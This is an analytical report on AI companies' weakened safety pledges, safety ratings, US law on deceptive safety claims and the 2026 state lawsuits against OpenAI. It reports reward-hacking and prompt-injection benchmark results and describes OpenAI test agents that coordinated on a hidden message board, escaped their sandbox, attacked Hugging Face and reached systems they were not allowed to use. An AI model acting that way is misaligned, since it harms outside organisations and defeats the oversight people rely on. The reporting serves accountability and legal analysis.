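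### Pledges that developers rewrote

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It published version 2.0 in October 2024 and version 3.0 in February 2026, and has revised the policy four more times since, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Version 3.0 dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under that version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

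The argument for the change is that a pause by one company may not make anyone safer. If a careful developer stops and its rivals continue, the most powerful models will come from less careful companies, and the developer that stopped will have less money for safety research and less influence over the rest. Anthropic and OpenAI both said in 2026 they support having the option to slow or pause frontier development. But the Future of Life Institute notes that they would do so only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

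The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks in the world have changed, and must announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The reasoning is based on marginal risk, since strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm once anyone can get dangerous help from a rival's model.

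Stelling and colleagues object that when developers measure risk relative to competitors, they can all weaken their standards together over time. OpenAI's conditions reduce this danger but don't remove it. If its safeguards blocked 95% of attempts to get help with an attack and a rival's blocked 40%, OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. A third developer could then cite OpenAI's 60% to justify weakening its own safeguards. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether that condition is met. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the internal Safety Advisory Group, which would at least make it harder for leadership to influence that decision.

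The institute's panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Reviewers complained of "moving goalposts" and said the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute asked Anthropic to reverse the change in version 3.0. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had started to erode before governments had created a durable replacement.

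The companies are right that a unilateral pause may achieve little, but this was just as true when they made the pledges, and competition was the obvious reason for wanting a pledge. A developer loses most by pausing when its rivals are close behind, which is when version 3.0 excuses Anthropic from pausing. Anthropic now promises to stop only when it would lose relatively little by doing so. In Spence's terms, such a promise is a weak signal, because a much less careful company could also make it without losing much.

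The new condition is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. The promise not to develop a model whose risks exceed the thresholds has no exception for a developer with close competitors. Each company sets its own thresholds, so it may be able to technically keep the promise by raising them. In Anthropic's favour, it made the change in a numbered version of a public document, where critics could find it within days. Stelling and colleagues found other revisions that weakened a commitment without a clear justification. Without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell these from legitimate updates.

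A company that makes a weaker pledge won't necessarily behave worse. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements in response to a rival, but it paused some training and evaluation in 2026 as Astra approached the critical level. A pledge matters because outsiders can see in advance what the company has committed to do and hold it to that.

### Good paper, bad practice

The three studies that produced overall scores for several of the same companies agree on the leaders, but much less on everyone else.

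| Company | Score on White House pledges (Wang and colleagues, evidence to December 2024) | Score for safety framework (Stelling and colleagues, 2025) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute, July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
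| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

Meta's framework scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind's, although Google did better in the other two columns. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta describes its threat scenarios and its monitoring after release in more detail, while Google uses phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They gave no credit for research or system cards, where Google is stronger. IBM is a more extreme case, because it leads the transparency index by disclosing a great deal about its models but never published the framework for severe risks that it promised at Seoul.

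These differences are mostly harmless, because a reader can see what each study measured. All the studies depend heavily on documents, though, which is a more serious problem. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may overrate a company that makes detailed commitments and doesn't follow them, and underrate one that does careful work and writes little about it. They say outsiders can't tell the two apart without independent audits. They also couldn't judge quality, so a company earned credit for promising an outside audit even if it then chose an incompetent auditor, and for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold was too high to catch anything.

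Wang and colleagues faced the same difficulty with the pledge to protect children. They gave Meta the point because it works with two child-protection organisations, Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, although they note that the encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Their rule was to credit any constructive step, whatever else the company did. The rule is consistent, but a pass shows only that the company took at least one constructive step.

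OpenAI's record shows that a company can score well on safety and still have poor practices. It had the highest score in the White House study, and the Future of Life Institute ranked it first for risk assessment in July 2026, using evidence that ended on 3 June. Its agents attacked Hugging Face that July. A customer who read only the ranking would have concluded that OpenAI was the safest choice on risk assessment, the area where it was about to fail. The institute's experts had noticed some of this weakness and advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before using models widely inside the company.

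The scores can also miss work that a company has done but not published, though examples are hard to find because outsiders can't see that work. This error most likely affects the scores for protecting model weights, where disclosure carries a security risk. Some zeros there may also mean very little, since several signatories hardly develop models of their own. Even so, at least one company had published enough to pass each of the three tests, so some disclosure is possible. A regulator could also inspect the defences in private, so that a company would not have to risk its security to get a good score.

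One way around the problem is to test the models themselves. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the AI safety company Gray Swan has launched a tracker covering 17 benchmarks of how models behave as agents. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without completing its task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and two of Anthropic's models in 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another benchmark measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. They succeeded 94.3% of the time against an open model from Nvidia.

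A single grade for Google would hide the difference between those two results, and no framework would have revealed it. But the tracker may not be fully independent. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, also chairs OpenAI's safety committee, and OpenAI's model came first for reward hacking. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model did worst on prompt injection, so there is little evidence of favouritism. Still, buyers would have more reason to trust the ranking if someone with no role at any of the developers could repeat the tests and get the same results.

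## When a safety claim is deceptive in law

In the United States, a developer can break the law by making a false safety claim even if it believed the claim. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone or that it misled any particular customer. That makes deception much easier to prove than fraud. In AI safety cases, the dispute is more likely to be over whether the developer made a factual claim and whether the claim mattered to its customers.

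### The test for deception

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a policy statement that it still uses. A practice is deceptive if it involves a representation or omission that is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably. The representation or omission must also be material, meaning it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

A representation can be express or implied. "Our chatbot refuses to discuss suicide methods" is an express claim. An advertisement that shows a ten-year-old using the chatbot alone in her bedroom implies that it is suitable for children, even if the advertisement never mentions age. The FTC works out implied claims from the advertisement as a whole, and sometimes needs a survey or other evidence of how people understood the advertisement.

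An omission is deceptive only if it makes something the seller says or implies misleading, so leaving information out can be legal even when consumers would benefit from having it. A developer that publishes no test results and makes no safety claims therefore runs little risk of a deception charge, although selling a product implies that it is fit for its purpose. But if the developer advertises how well its model resists attacks in English and doesn't mention that it does much worse in other languages, the omission could be deceptive.

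The FTC then considers how a reasonable member of the intended audience would understand the claim. It judges an advertisement for children by its effect on an ordinary child, and one for doctors by what doctors know. If a claim has two reasonable readings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. This puts developers with loosely worded frameworks at risk. OpenAI conceded that its Preparedness Framework was "ambiguous" when it rejected The Midas Project's accusation, but ambiguity is no defence to deception if the critics' reading was reasonable. The FTC would still have to show that the wording mattered to customers.

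Small print often doesn't correct a misleading claim. The FTC warned that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because many people read only the headline. If a company advertises a safeguard as reliable, disclosing on page 150 of a system card that the safeguard often fails wouldn't necessarily excuse the advertisement.

The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material. An AI developer could still dispute this, because many commitments by frontier developers concern danger to strangers, such as someone using a model to attack a power grid. The developer could argue that customers chose its model for its coding ability and wouldn't have switched over a missing biosecurity test. The FTC could answer with a survey of customers, or with evidence that a product with the advertised feature costs more than one without it. It could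 also point out that companies seldom advertise things they think customers don't care about.

### Evidence has to come first

In a 1972 case against Pfizer, the FTC warned that an advertising claim made without a reasonable basis was unlawful even if it was true, as *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* recounts. The reasoning is that people who hear a factual claim assume the company has grounds for it.

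The FTC (1984) reaffirmed that companies must have this evidence, called substantiation, before they publish a claim. Tests run afterwards don't undo the violation, though the FTC may consider them when it decides whether to bring a case or how broad an order should be.

If an advertisement says "tests prove" a claim, the company must have tests that prove it. In other cases, the FTC decides how much evidence is reasonable by considering the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts would expect. For health and safety claims, it has generally required "competent and reliable scientific evidence", as it explained in a statement on homeopathic drugs.

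These factors can conflict when applied to AI. A false claim that a model won't help anyone make a biological weapon could lead to thousands of deaths, which is a reason to demand a lot of evidence. But realistic trials are expensive, and experts disagree about which ones would be enough. A developer could run a few cheap automated tests and argue that nobody in the field expected more.

The minimum evidence needed is easier to work out for a numerical claim. Suppose a developer says its safeguard blocks 99% of attacks. If it tries 300 attacks chosen at random and all fail, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% get through. To support a claim of fewer than one error in 100,000 outputs with the same confidence, it would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no errors. The sample must also resemble real use, since blocking 300 of last year's attacks is weak evidence about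 new ones.

### Puffery and opinion

The FTC generally doesn't pursue puffery, meaning exaggerations that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, but context can turn puffery into a factual claim. One company argued that calling its television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery. The FTC disagreed because the rest of the advertising was so exaggerated that the phrase made people more likely to believe the antenna was better than others. The FTC might also treat "world-class safety" as a factual claim if it were printed above a list of test results.

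Calling a claim an opinion gives a company only limited protection. Under the 1983 statement, the FTC can challenge an opinion that the company doesn't honestly hold, that misrepresents its basis, or that consumers reasonably take to imply facts.

The advertising industry's watchdog can be strict about boasts that might pass for puffery. The National Advertising Division (NAD), part of BBB National Programs, hears companies' complaints about competitors' advertisements and recommends changes. In September 2026 it ruled on AI hearing aids made by Starkey Laboratories, according to Legal 500's *NAD’s AI-washing Cases Remind Advertisers To Qualify Performance Claims* (2026). Starkey promised "better hearing all around", but more than 40% of the people in its consumer study had no preference between hearing aids, above the NAD's 20% limit for such an unqualified claim. Starkey also couldn't support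 its claim to be "the leader in hearing healthcare", as opposed to "a" leader. It agreed to modify or drop the claims.

Starkey had used an AI tool to test its hearing aids, and the NAD said companies must validate such tests for the particular claim they are making. AI developers often use one model to grade another model's answers, so the same objection could apply to their safety scores. In other cases, the NAD has treated "industry-leading" as a factual claim that needs a comparison with competitors, so a developer that advertises "the safest AI model" should expect a rival to ask for one. The NAD has also rejected a broad claim that an AI product was "proven" to work, but accepted a narrower claim that gave a specific percentage for a particular community. A favourable NAD decision doesn't protect a company from the FTC, which reaches its own conclusions.

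### Unfairness and state law

A developer that makes no claims can still commit an unfair practice. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC (1980) set out this test, and Congress later wrote it into the statute. An injury can be substantial if it does a small harm to a large number of people or creates a significant risk of concrete harm.

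One of the FTC's examples was a seller that withholds critical performance data, or never generates it, and so leaves buyers unable to compare products. A developer that skips its safety tests could fit this description. The FTC accepted that people could in theory avoid almost any injury by hiring experts to test everything they buy, but that individual consumers may not be able to afford this.

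Weighing harms against benefits would probably be the hardest part of an unfairness case. A developer would count everything useful that its chatbot does for millions of people. The FTC would want to count only the benefit of the practice it was challenging, such as releasing a model three weeks early by skipping a test. The narrower comparison makes more sense, because customers could have had nearly all of the chatbot's benefits even if the developer had run the test.

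State consumer protection laws mostly resemble the FTC Act, but they differ in who can sue and how much companies may have to pay. Most states let consumers sue, which the FTC Act does not. The FTC also generally can't seek a civil penalty for a company's first deceptive claim, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of winning refunds in court. Texas can seek up to $10,000 per violation, even for a first violation, according to the National Law Review.

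States also define unfairness differently. North Carolina's courts did not require that consumers be unable to reasonably avoid the injury, and Sawchak (2012) argued that they should, because their decisions had become unpredictable. If a chatbot harmed a teenager whose parents had not switched on the available controls, the developer could argue to the FTC that the parents could reasonably have avoided the harm. A state without this requirement could give that argument less weight.

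### What investors can rely on

Securities law covers misleading statements to people who buy shares in a company, public or private. The statement must be material, which here means a reasonable investor would consider it important. Shareholders who sue under the main anti-fraud rule must also show that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it.

A safety claim may be material to investors even if customers ignore it. For example, investors have reason to care whether a developer's sandbox is secure, because if a model escaped, the developer could face lawsuits and delays to its next model.

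The leading case on opinions is the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Omnicare*. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful, and the government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead investors if the company doesn't hold it, if it contains a false fact, or if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached the opinion. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or while knowing that the government disagrees.

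"We believe our model is safe" works the same way. A reasonable investor would assume that the developer had tested the model and that the results broadly supported the belief. The statement could mislead if the developer had run no serious tests, or if its own safety team had concluded that the model was dangerous. One junior researcher's doubts probably wouldn't make it misleading, because investors know that companies form opinions from conflicting evidence. *Omnicare* concerned documents that companies file when they sell shares to the public, but several appeals courts have applied its reasoning to other statements to investors.

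Investors filed more AI-related class actions in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to *AI Washing Litigation* (2026) by the law firm Torys. Many of the suits allege that companies exaggerated what their AI could do or how much money it would make. Torys expects courts to have trouble separating statements that were misleading when companies made them from forecasts that turned out wrong. Courts would face the same difficulty with a developer's prediction that its next model will be safe.

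### Cases that ended in settlements

Evolv Technologies sells AI-powered weapon scanners, and its customers include more than 800 schools. In November 2024, the FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. According to the FTC, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials then made the system more sensitive, which led to a false alarm rate of 50%. The proposed court order banned Evolv from misrepresenting its scanners' performance or test results and required it to let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv replied that the FTC had not challenged "the fundamental effectiveness of our technology", as quoted in PYMNTS's *FTC: Evolv Oversold Abilities of AI-Powered Weapon Detector*. That is true, but a scanner can work fairly well and still miss knives that its maker promised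 to catch.

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC (2025) alleged that the company never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer or hired lawyers to check its work. The final order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop comparing its service to a real lawyer without sufficient evidence. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The FTC didn't need to prove how badly the chatbot performed to make its main charge, because the company had nothing to support the comparison.

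IntelliVision advertised facial recognition software with "zero gender or racial bias". The company said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. IntelliVision also claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, but the FTC found that its algorithms were not among the top 100 in public tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*. The FTC's final order, approved 5–0, bans the company from making claims about accuracy or bias unless it has competent and reliable tests to support them. At the time, each breach of such an order carried a penalty of up to $51,744.

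A company's claim can also be deceptive if it is broader than the evidence behind it. The FTC alleged that Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, had evidence of the tool's accuracy only on academic writing but advertised it more broadly. A developer that tested its safeguards only on short conversations would have a similar problem if it advertised them without stating that limit.

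In December 2025 the FTC voted 2–0 to set aside one of its AI settlements, a 2024 order that banned Rytr from offering any service that generated reviews. Rytr sold a writing tool that could produce detailed customer reviews in seconds, and the FTC's theory was that this gave its customers the means to deceive people. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains that Rytr had not written deceptive advertisements itself, that its tool had legitimate uses, and that the complaint did not show that Rytr knew its customers were publishing fake reviews. The unfairness charge also failed, because the complaint did not adequately show that the tool had injured anyone or was likely to.

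The reversal makes it harder to hold a developer responsible merely because customers could misuse its model. It doesn't protect a developer that makes false claims about the model, and the reversal order cites DoNotPay as an example of enforcement the FTC intends to continue. But the FTC also gave a political reason for withdrawing the original order, saying that it conflicted with President Trump's policy on AI innovation. A company under a consent order may therefore hope that a new administration will release it early.

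Texas reached a settlement in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, meaning that its summaries almost never contained serious errors. Texas considered this "likely inaccurate", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The settlement lasts five years, carries no civil penalty, and requires Pieces either to explain clearly what its metrics mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated the rate accurately. The company had produced 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. That is plenty for a proper test, but it would be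 difficult to get qualified people to check 300,000 of them.

In March 2024 the SEC announced settlements with two investment firms in its first AI-washing cases. Delphia, which had claimed AI capabilities it didn't have, paid $225,000, and Global Predictions, which had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", paid $175,000. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a voice system for drive-through restaurants, since most orders still needed human help, but it imposed no penalty.

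According to Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026), the SEC brought no cases focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026, then three in August and September. In the first, it alleged that GenesisAI had invented a customer waiting list for its AI model marketplace and that the marketplace was never commercially viable. GenesisAI and its former chief executive accepted a permanent injunction, and he agreed to give up $50,000 plus interest and pay a $50,000 penalty. In the other two cases, which are still pending, the SEC alleges that Cryptoaiml claimed 98% accuracy for trading signals without having a real trading platform, and that TSAI Pro rented out trading bots that didn't exist.

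In October 2026 the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, said the agency would act where disclosures about AI fell short, according to an article by lawyers in the National Law Review (2026). The article predicts that the main issue will be whether companies are honest about their AI spending and the profits they expect from it. Its list of things to check doesn't include safety claims.

### Five typical sentences

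The table ranks five common safety claims by how easily a US regulator could challenge them if the developer fell short.

| Claim | Legal exposure | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "99% of attacks are blocked" | High | The developer must already have tests that support the number |
| "Our sandbox is isolated" | Fairly high | It is a factual claim, but customers may not care about it |
| "We test before every release" | Medium | One untested release makes it false, but "test" could mean very little |
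| "We will pause if a threshold is crossed" | Fairly low | It concerns the future, and the developer may control the threshold |
| "Safety is our priority" | Low | It is usually puffery |

The claim "99% of attacks are blocked" is the riskiest because the FTC could ask for the tests and win if they were inadequate, without showing that the true figure was lower. The number may also mislead even if it is accurate. If the safeguard stops 99% of attempts and each attempt has an independent chance of success, an attacker who tries 15 times has a 14% chance of getting through, and one who tries 100 times has a 63% chance. A customer could reasonably think that 99% of attackers fail, so the developer should state how many attempts it allowed.

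The claim "Our sandbox is isolated" is false if a model can reach the internet from inside, whether or not the developer knew. The developer also needs evidence for the claim before making it, such as a serious attempt by its own staff to break out of the sandbox. The developer might reply that security specialists know no sandbox is perfect and would read "isolated" as meaning reasonable precautions, but this defence would be weak if it had already seen its agents get out. Materiality is a bigger obstacle, because few people choose a chatbot because of the sandbox in which its maker tests other models, though investors have more reason to care.

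A regulator could check the claim "We test before every release" by comparing a list of releases with the developer's test records. The developer's best defence would be to define "test" and "release" loosely, by counting a ten-minute automated check as a test or calling an updated model a minor version that didn't need one. But it is liable if a reasonable reading of the claim is false, and customers could reasonably assume that it tested the version they use for serious dangers. The developer would take on much more risk if it also said which tests it runs.

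A developer's promise to pause if a model crosses a threshold is easiest to challenge if it was misleading when published. The promise implies that the developer has set a threshold, measures its models against it and has given someone the authority to stop work, so it misleads people if any of this is untrue. A developer that has privately decided to continue whatever happens is in a worse position, because it is misrepresenting its intentions. A later change of mind doesn't by itself make the promise false. The FTC does count failure to perform promised services as a deceptive practice, but a developer could argue that customers were paying for a model and not for a pause. Withdrawing the promise openly, as Anthropic did with its own pledge in February 2026, avoids misleading new customers.

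The statement "Safety is our priority" commits a developer to almost nothing on its own, and it is hard to disprove because almost any company can point to some safety work. It could become evidence in a larger case if the developer made it alongside false factual claims, or if internal messages showed that executives regarded it as a joke.

### Why frontier developers are harder to challenge

Most of the settled cases concern relatively small companies that exaggerated what their products could do. The largest payment was $1 million, from accessiBe, which the FTC accused of overstating how well its tool made websites accessible. The hypothetical developer with a turnover of $40 billion takes in that much every 13 minutes. Because all these companies settled, their cases produced no court ruling on how much evidence an AI safety claim requires. A frontier developer can afford to contest that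 question in court.

The evidence was also easier to get in the Evolv and IntelliVision cases. A stabbing exposed the gap in Evolv's claims, and a government laboratory had already ranked IntelliVision's algorithms. To prove that a frontier developer skipped a test for dangerous biological knowledge, a regulator would probably need the company's own records.

Even with those records, it might struggle to say what the developer owed its customers. A scanner that misses a knife has clearly failed, but experts still disagree about what would show that a model can't help with a cyberattack. Many safety promises also appear in long technical documents read mainly by governments and researchers. A developer could argue, usually correctly, that ordinary customers never read its framework. Investors, and large businesses that asked for the framework before signing a contract, would make better witnesses.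 California's SB 53 avoids part of this problem by separately banning certain false statements about catastrophic risk.

A regulator can challenge a safety claim without proving that the model is unsafe. It can pick a narrow factual claim from a developer's advertising and demand the evidence the company had when it published the claim. The FTC normally makes such demands in private, through a letter or a formal order. A developer should be able to answer quickly if it ran the test behind the claim before publishing, but if it has to run the test after receiving the demand, it has already broken the law.

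## The 2026 lawsuits over AI developers' safety claims

Between June and November 2026, Florida, California and a group of eight states sued OpenAI over its public statements about safety. Florida and the eight states object mainly to claims about ChatGPT, while California objects to claims about how OpenAI tests its models. The states still have to prove their accusations.

### Florida and the advertising of ChatGPT

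Florida sued five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman personally on 1 June. *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) opens with the words "Not so", in reply to OpenAI's web page for parents about ChatGPT's parental controls.

Florida says OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety and competence. It cites OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and the company's assurances to parents, including a claim on LinkedIn that ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default. On competence, the state cites advertisements in which ChatGPT helps people run a 2,000-acre farm, fix cars and look after their health. Altman also promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The state says OpenAI didn't mention in the advertisements that ChatGPT can be wrong.

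Florida argues that ChatGPT is unreliable, citing a study in which AI assistants made errors in about 45% of their answers about the news, and court fines for lawyers who cited cases ChatGPT had invented. It argues that ChatGPT is also unsafe, citing researchers who posed as teenagers and received detailed plans for drug use and restrictive diets after only a brief warning. The state also describes several deaths. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide after long conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him. The gunman in a fatal 2025 shooting at Florida State University allegedly asked ChatGPT beforehand about guns and about how many victims would attract national attention.

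The examples of errors are weaker evidence than they look. An advertisement that shows a farmer using ChatGPT successfully isn't false just because it sometimes fails, so Florida has to persuade a court that viewers would think they could rely on ChatGPT without checking its answers. The 45% figure covers several companies' assistants, not just ChatGPT. OpenAI can also point to the on-screen notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, although small print doesn't always correct a misleading advertisement.

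The claim about teenagers is easier to test, because a protection that works by default has to work before a parent does anything. Florida alleges that the free version of ChatGPT doesn't verify users' ages and that parents receive alerts only if they link their account to their child's, and then only in "limited situations". If so, a child who claims to be an adult may get no protection. But the researchers who posed as teenagers published their results in August 2025, a month before OpenAI introduced parental controls, so Florida will need newer tests to show that a claim about the current product is false.

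Florida's suit against OpenAI has ten counts. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists four for deceptive and unfair trade practices, two for negligence, two under product liability law, one for fraudulent misrepresentation and one for public nuisance. The state wants damages, the surrender of profits and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that it also wants a court to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

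Florida is suing Altman, alleging that he personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production. Other executives would find a judgment against Altman himself harder to ignore than a fine that shareholders pay. But the state has to connect him to particular decisions or statements, and his remark about Ph.D.-level experts may be puffery.

### Eight states in separate courts

On 14 October a bipartisan group of eight states filed their own suits. They say OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people when it was hurting children and giving adults dangerous medical advice. According to the Associated Press, they also allege that ChatGPT encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that ChatGPT has protections for children. That is also its best public answer to Florida, which makes much the same accusation.

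The reply would be good if ChatGPT rarely failed and OpenAI had said it could fail. It would be much weaker if OpenAI's own data showed that the protections often failed while the company was assuring parents that they worked. The states therefore need to know how often ChatGPT failed, and OpenAI probably has the best records.

The states also say that ChatGPT pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. Under this theory, the product itself can deceive even users who never saw an advertisement. A court might hesitate to treat a friendly tone as a factual claim, but the argument is stronger if a chatbot tells a teenager that it cares about him and he relies on that.

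The eight states sued in courts across the country, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The eight courts could reach different conclusions about the same advertisement. Defending itself in all of them is expensive for OpenAI, and an order from just one could lead it to change ChatGPT everywhere if a separate version for that state were impractical.

### California and the Hugging Face attack

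California's suit was the first by a state over cyberattacks by AI agents. It concerns a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well agents find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, mainly on an internal research model with reduced safeguards.

Not For Private Gain recounts that the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but began exchanging messages on an improvised board on 12 May. An OpenAI team noticed the board that month but did not understand its significance. In early July, staff accidentally wiped it while rebuilding a server that the agents had crashed, and three days later the agents found another way to communicate. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents then joined the attack on Hugging Face.

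The company's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and believe the attackers were looking for solutions to the test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of its agents until it heard about the attack from Hugging Face.

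The California Attorney General says OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it used robust monitoring and sandboxes strong enough to stop models from escaping. The state calls these statements misleading and alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Those policies included the Preparedness Framework, which called for continuous monitoring that OpenAI allegedly never put in place, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

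| Assurance, according to California | Facts the state sets against it | OpenAI's own account |
|---|---|---|
| It tests models in secure sandboxes | Agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face | The breakout was unprecedented, and new sandboxes will be more isolated |
| It monitors models robustly | It didn't put in place the monitoring its framework required | Its monitors of models' reasoning did not run on these tests |
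| It tests under strict control and constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs of escape for weeks | It learned of the loss of control after the attack |
| It hardened its security after July | On 20 September an agent escaped during training and reached an outside chatbot | It has strengthened safeguards across its research systems |

The claim about monitoring looks strongest, because OpenAI has admitted that the monitors weren't running. The claim about oversight depends more on what OpenAI promised. The lapse in this test would make "we monitor every test" plainly false, but "we monitor our most capable models" could still be true of most tests. The state also says OpenAI "ignored or missed" the warning signs, but only ignoring them would come close to fraud.

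The September escape may be more damaging than it first appears, because OpenAI had promised after the July attack to be able to intervene more quickly. California says OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, so the monitoring worked. But nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened.

California also relies on the number of incidents. OpenAI had admitted more than 80 to the state but had publicly reported only 27 by the time of the suit. The complaint describes agents gaining unauthorised access to a software repository, to foreign government databases containing health information and to OpenAI's own systems. Some of the incidents may have been trivial, but only OpenAI can show which.

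California served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) described it as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents and risks. California now says OpenAI answered with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state accuses the company of withholding the full list of incidents, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to. With the lawsuit, California can now also ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over the records.

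### The laws and penalties in California's case

The complaint's title page cites two laws. The first, the Unfair Competition Law, bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges under this law that OpenAI made misleading statements and that its agents accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. The second law lets the state ask a court to end a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues under this law that unsafe testing exposes businesses, public institutions and internet users to harm that outweighs the testing's social value, according to International Business Times UK.

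The state wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court found 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the maximum penalty would be $400,000. If it instead counted each of a million misled users as a violation, the maximum would be $5 billion. The injunction may matter more than the money. It would force OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

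California doesn't appear to be suing directly under SB 53. The title page doesn't mention that law, and the state is seeking the Unfair Competition Law's penalty, not the $1 million per violation that SB 53 allows. It could still use SB 53 indirectly, because a business practice that breaks another law can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. Even then, California might struggle to show that OpenAI broke the framework it wrote to comply with SB 53, because the agents escaped from an internal test and the framework is largely limited to models OpenAI deploys externally.

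### What the 2025 agreement binds OpenAI to

The title page doesn't mention California's 2025 agreement with OpenAI either. The state sued in the San Francisco court that the agreement names for disputes, but this is weak evidence that the suit relies on the agreement, since OpenAI is based in the city.

The California Attorney General used the agreement mainly to settle who controls safety decisions after the restructuring. On safety and security matters, the for-profit company's board may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee has the right to approve the company's actions in this area, and its chair can attend all of the for-profit board's meetings. The company must report publicly on its progress towards its mission at least once a year. Its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter,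 and OpenAI must provide timely information beforehand. Neither side can end the agreement alone.

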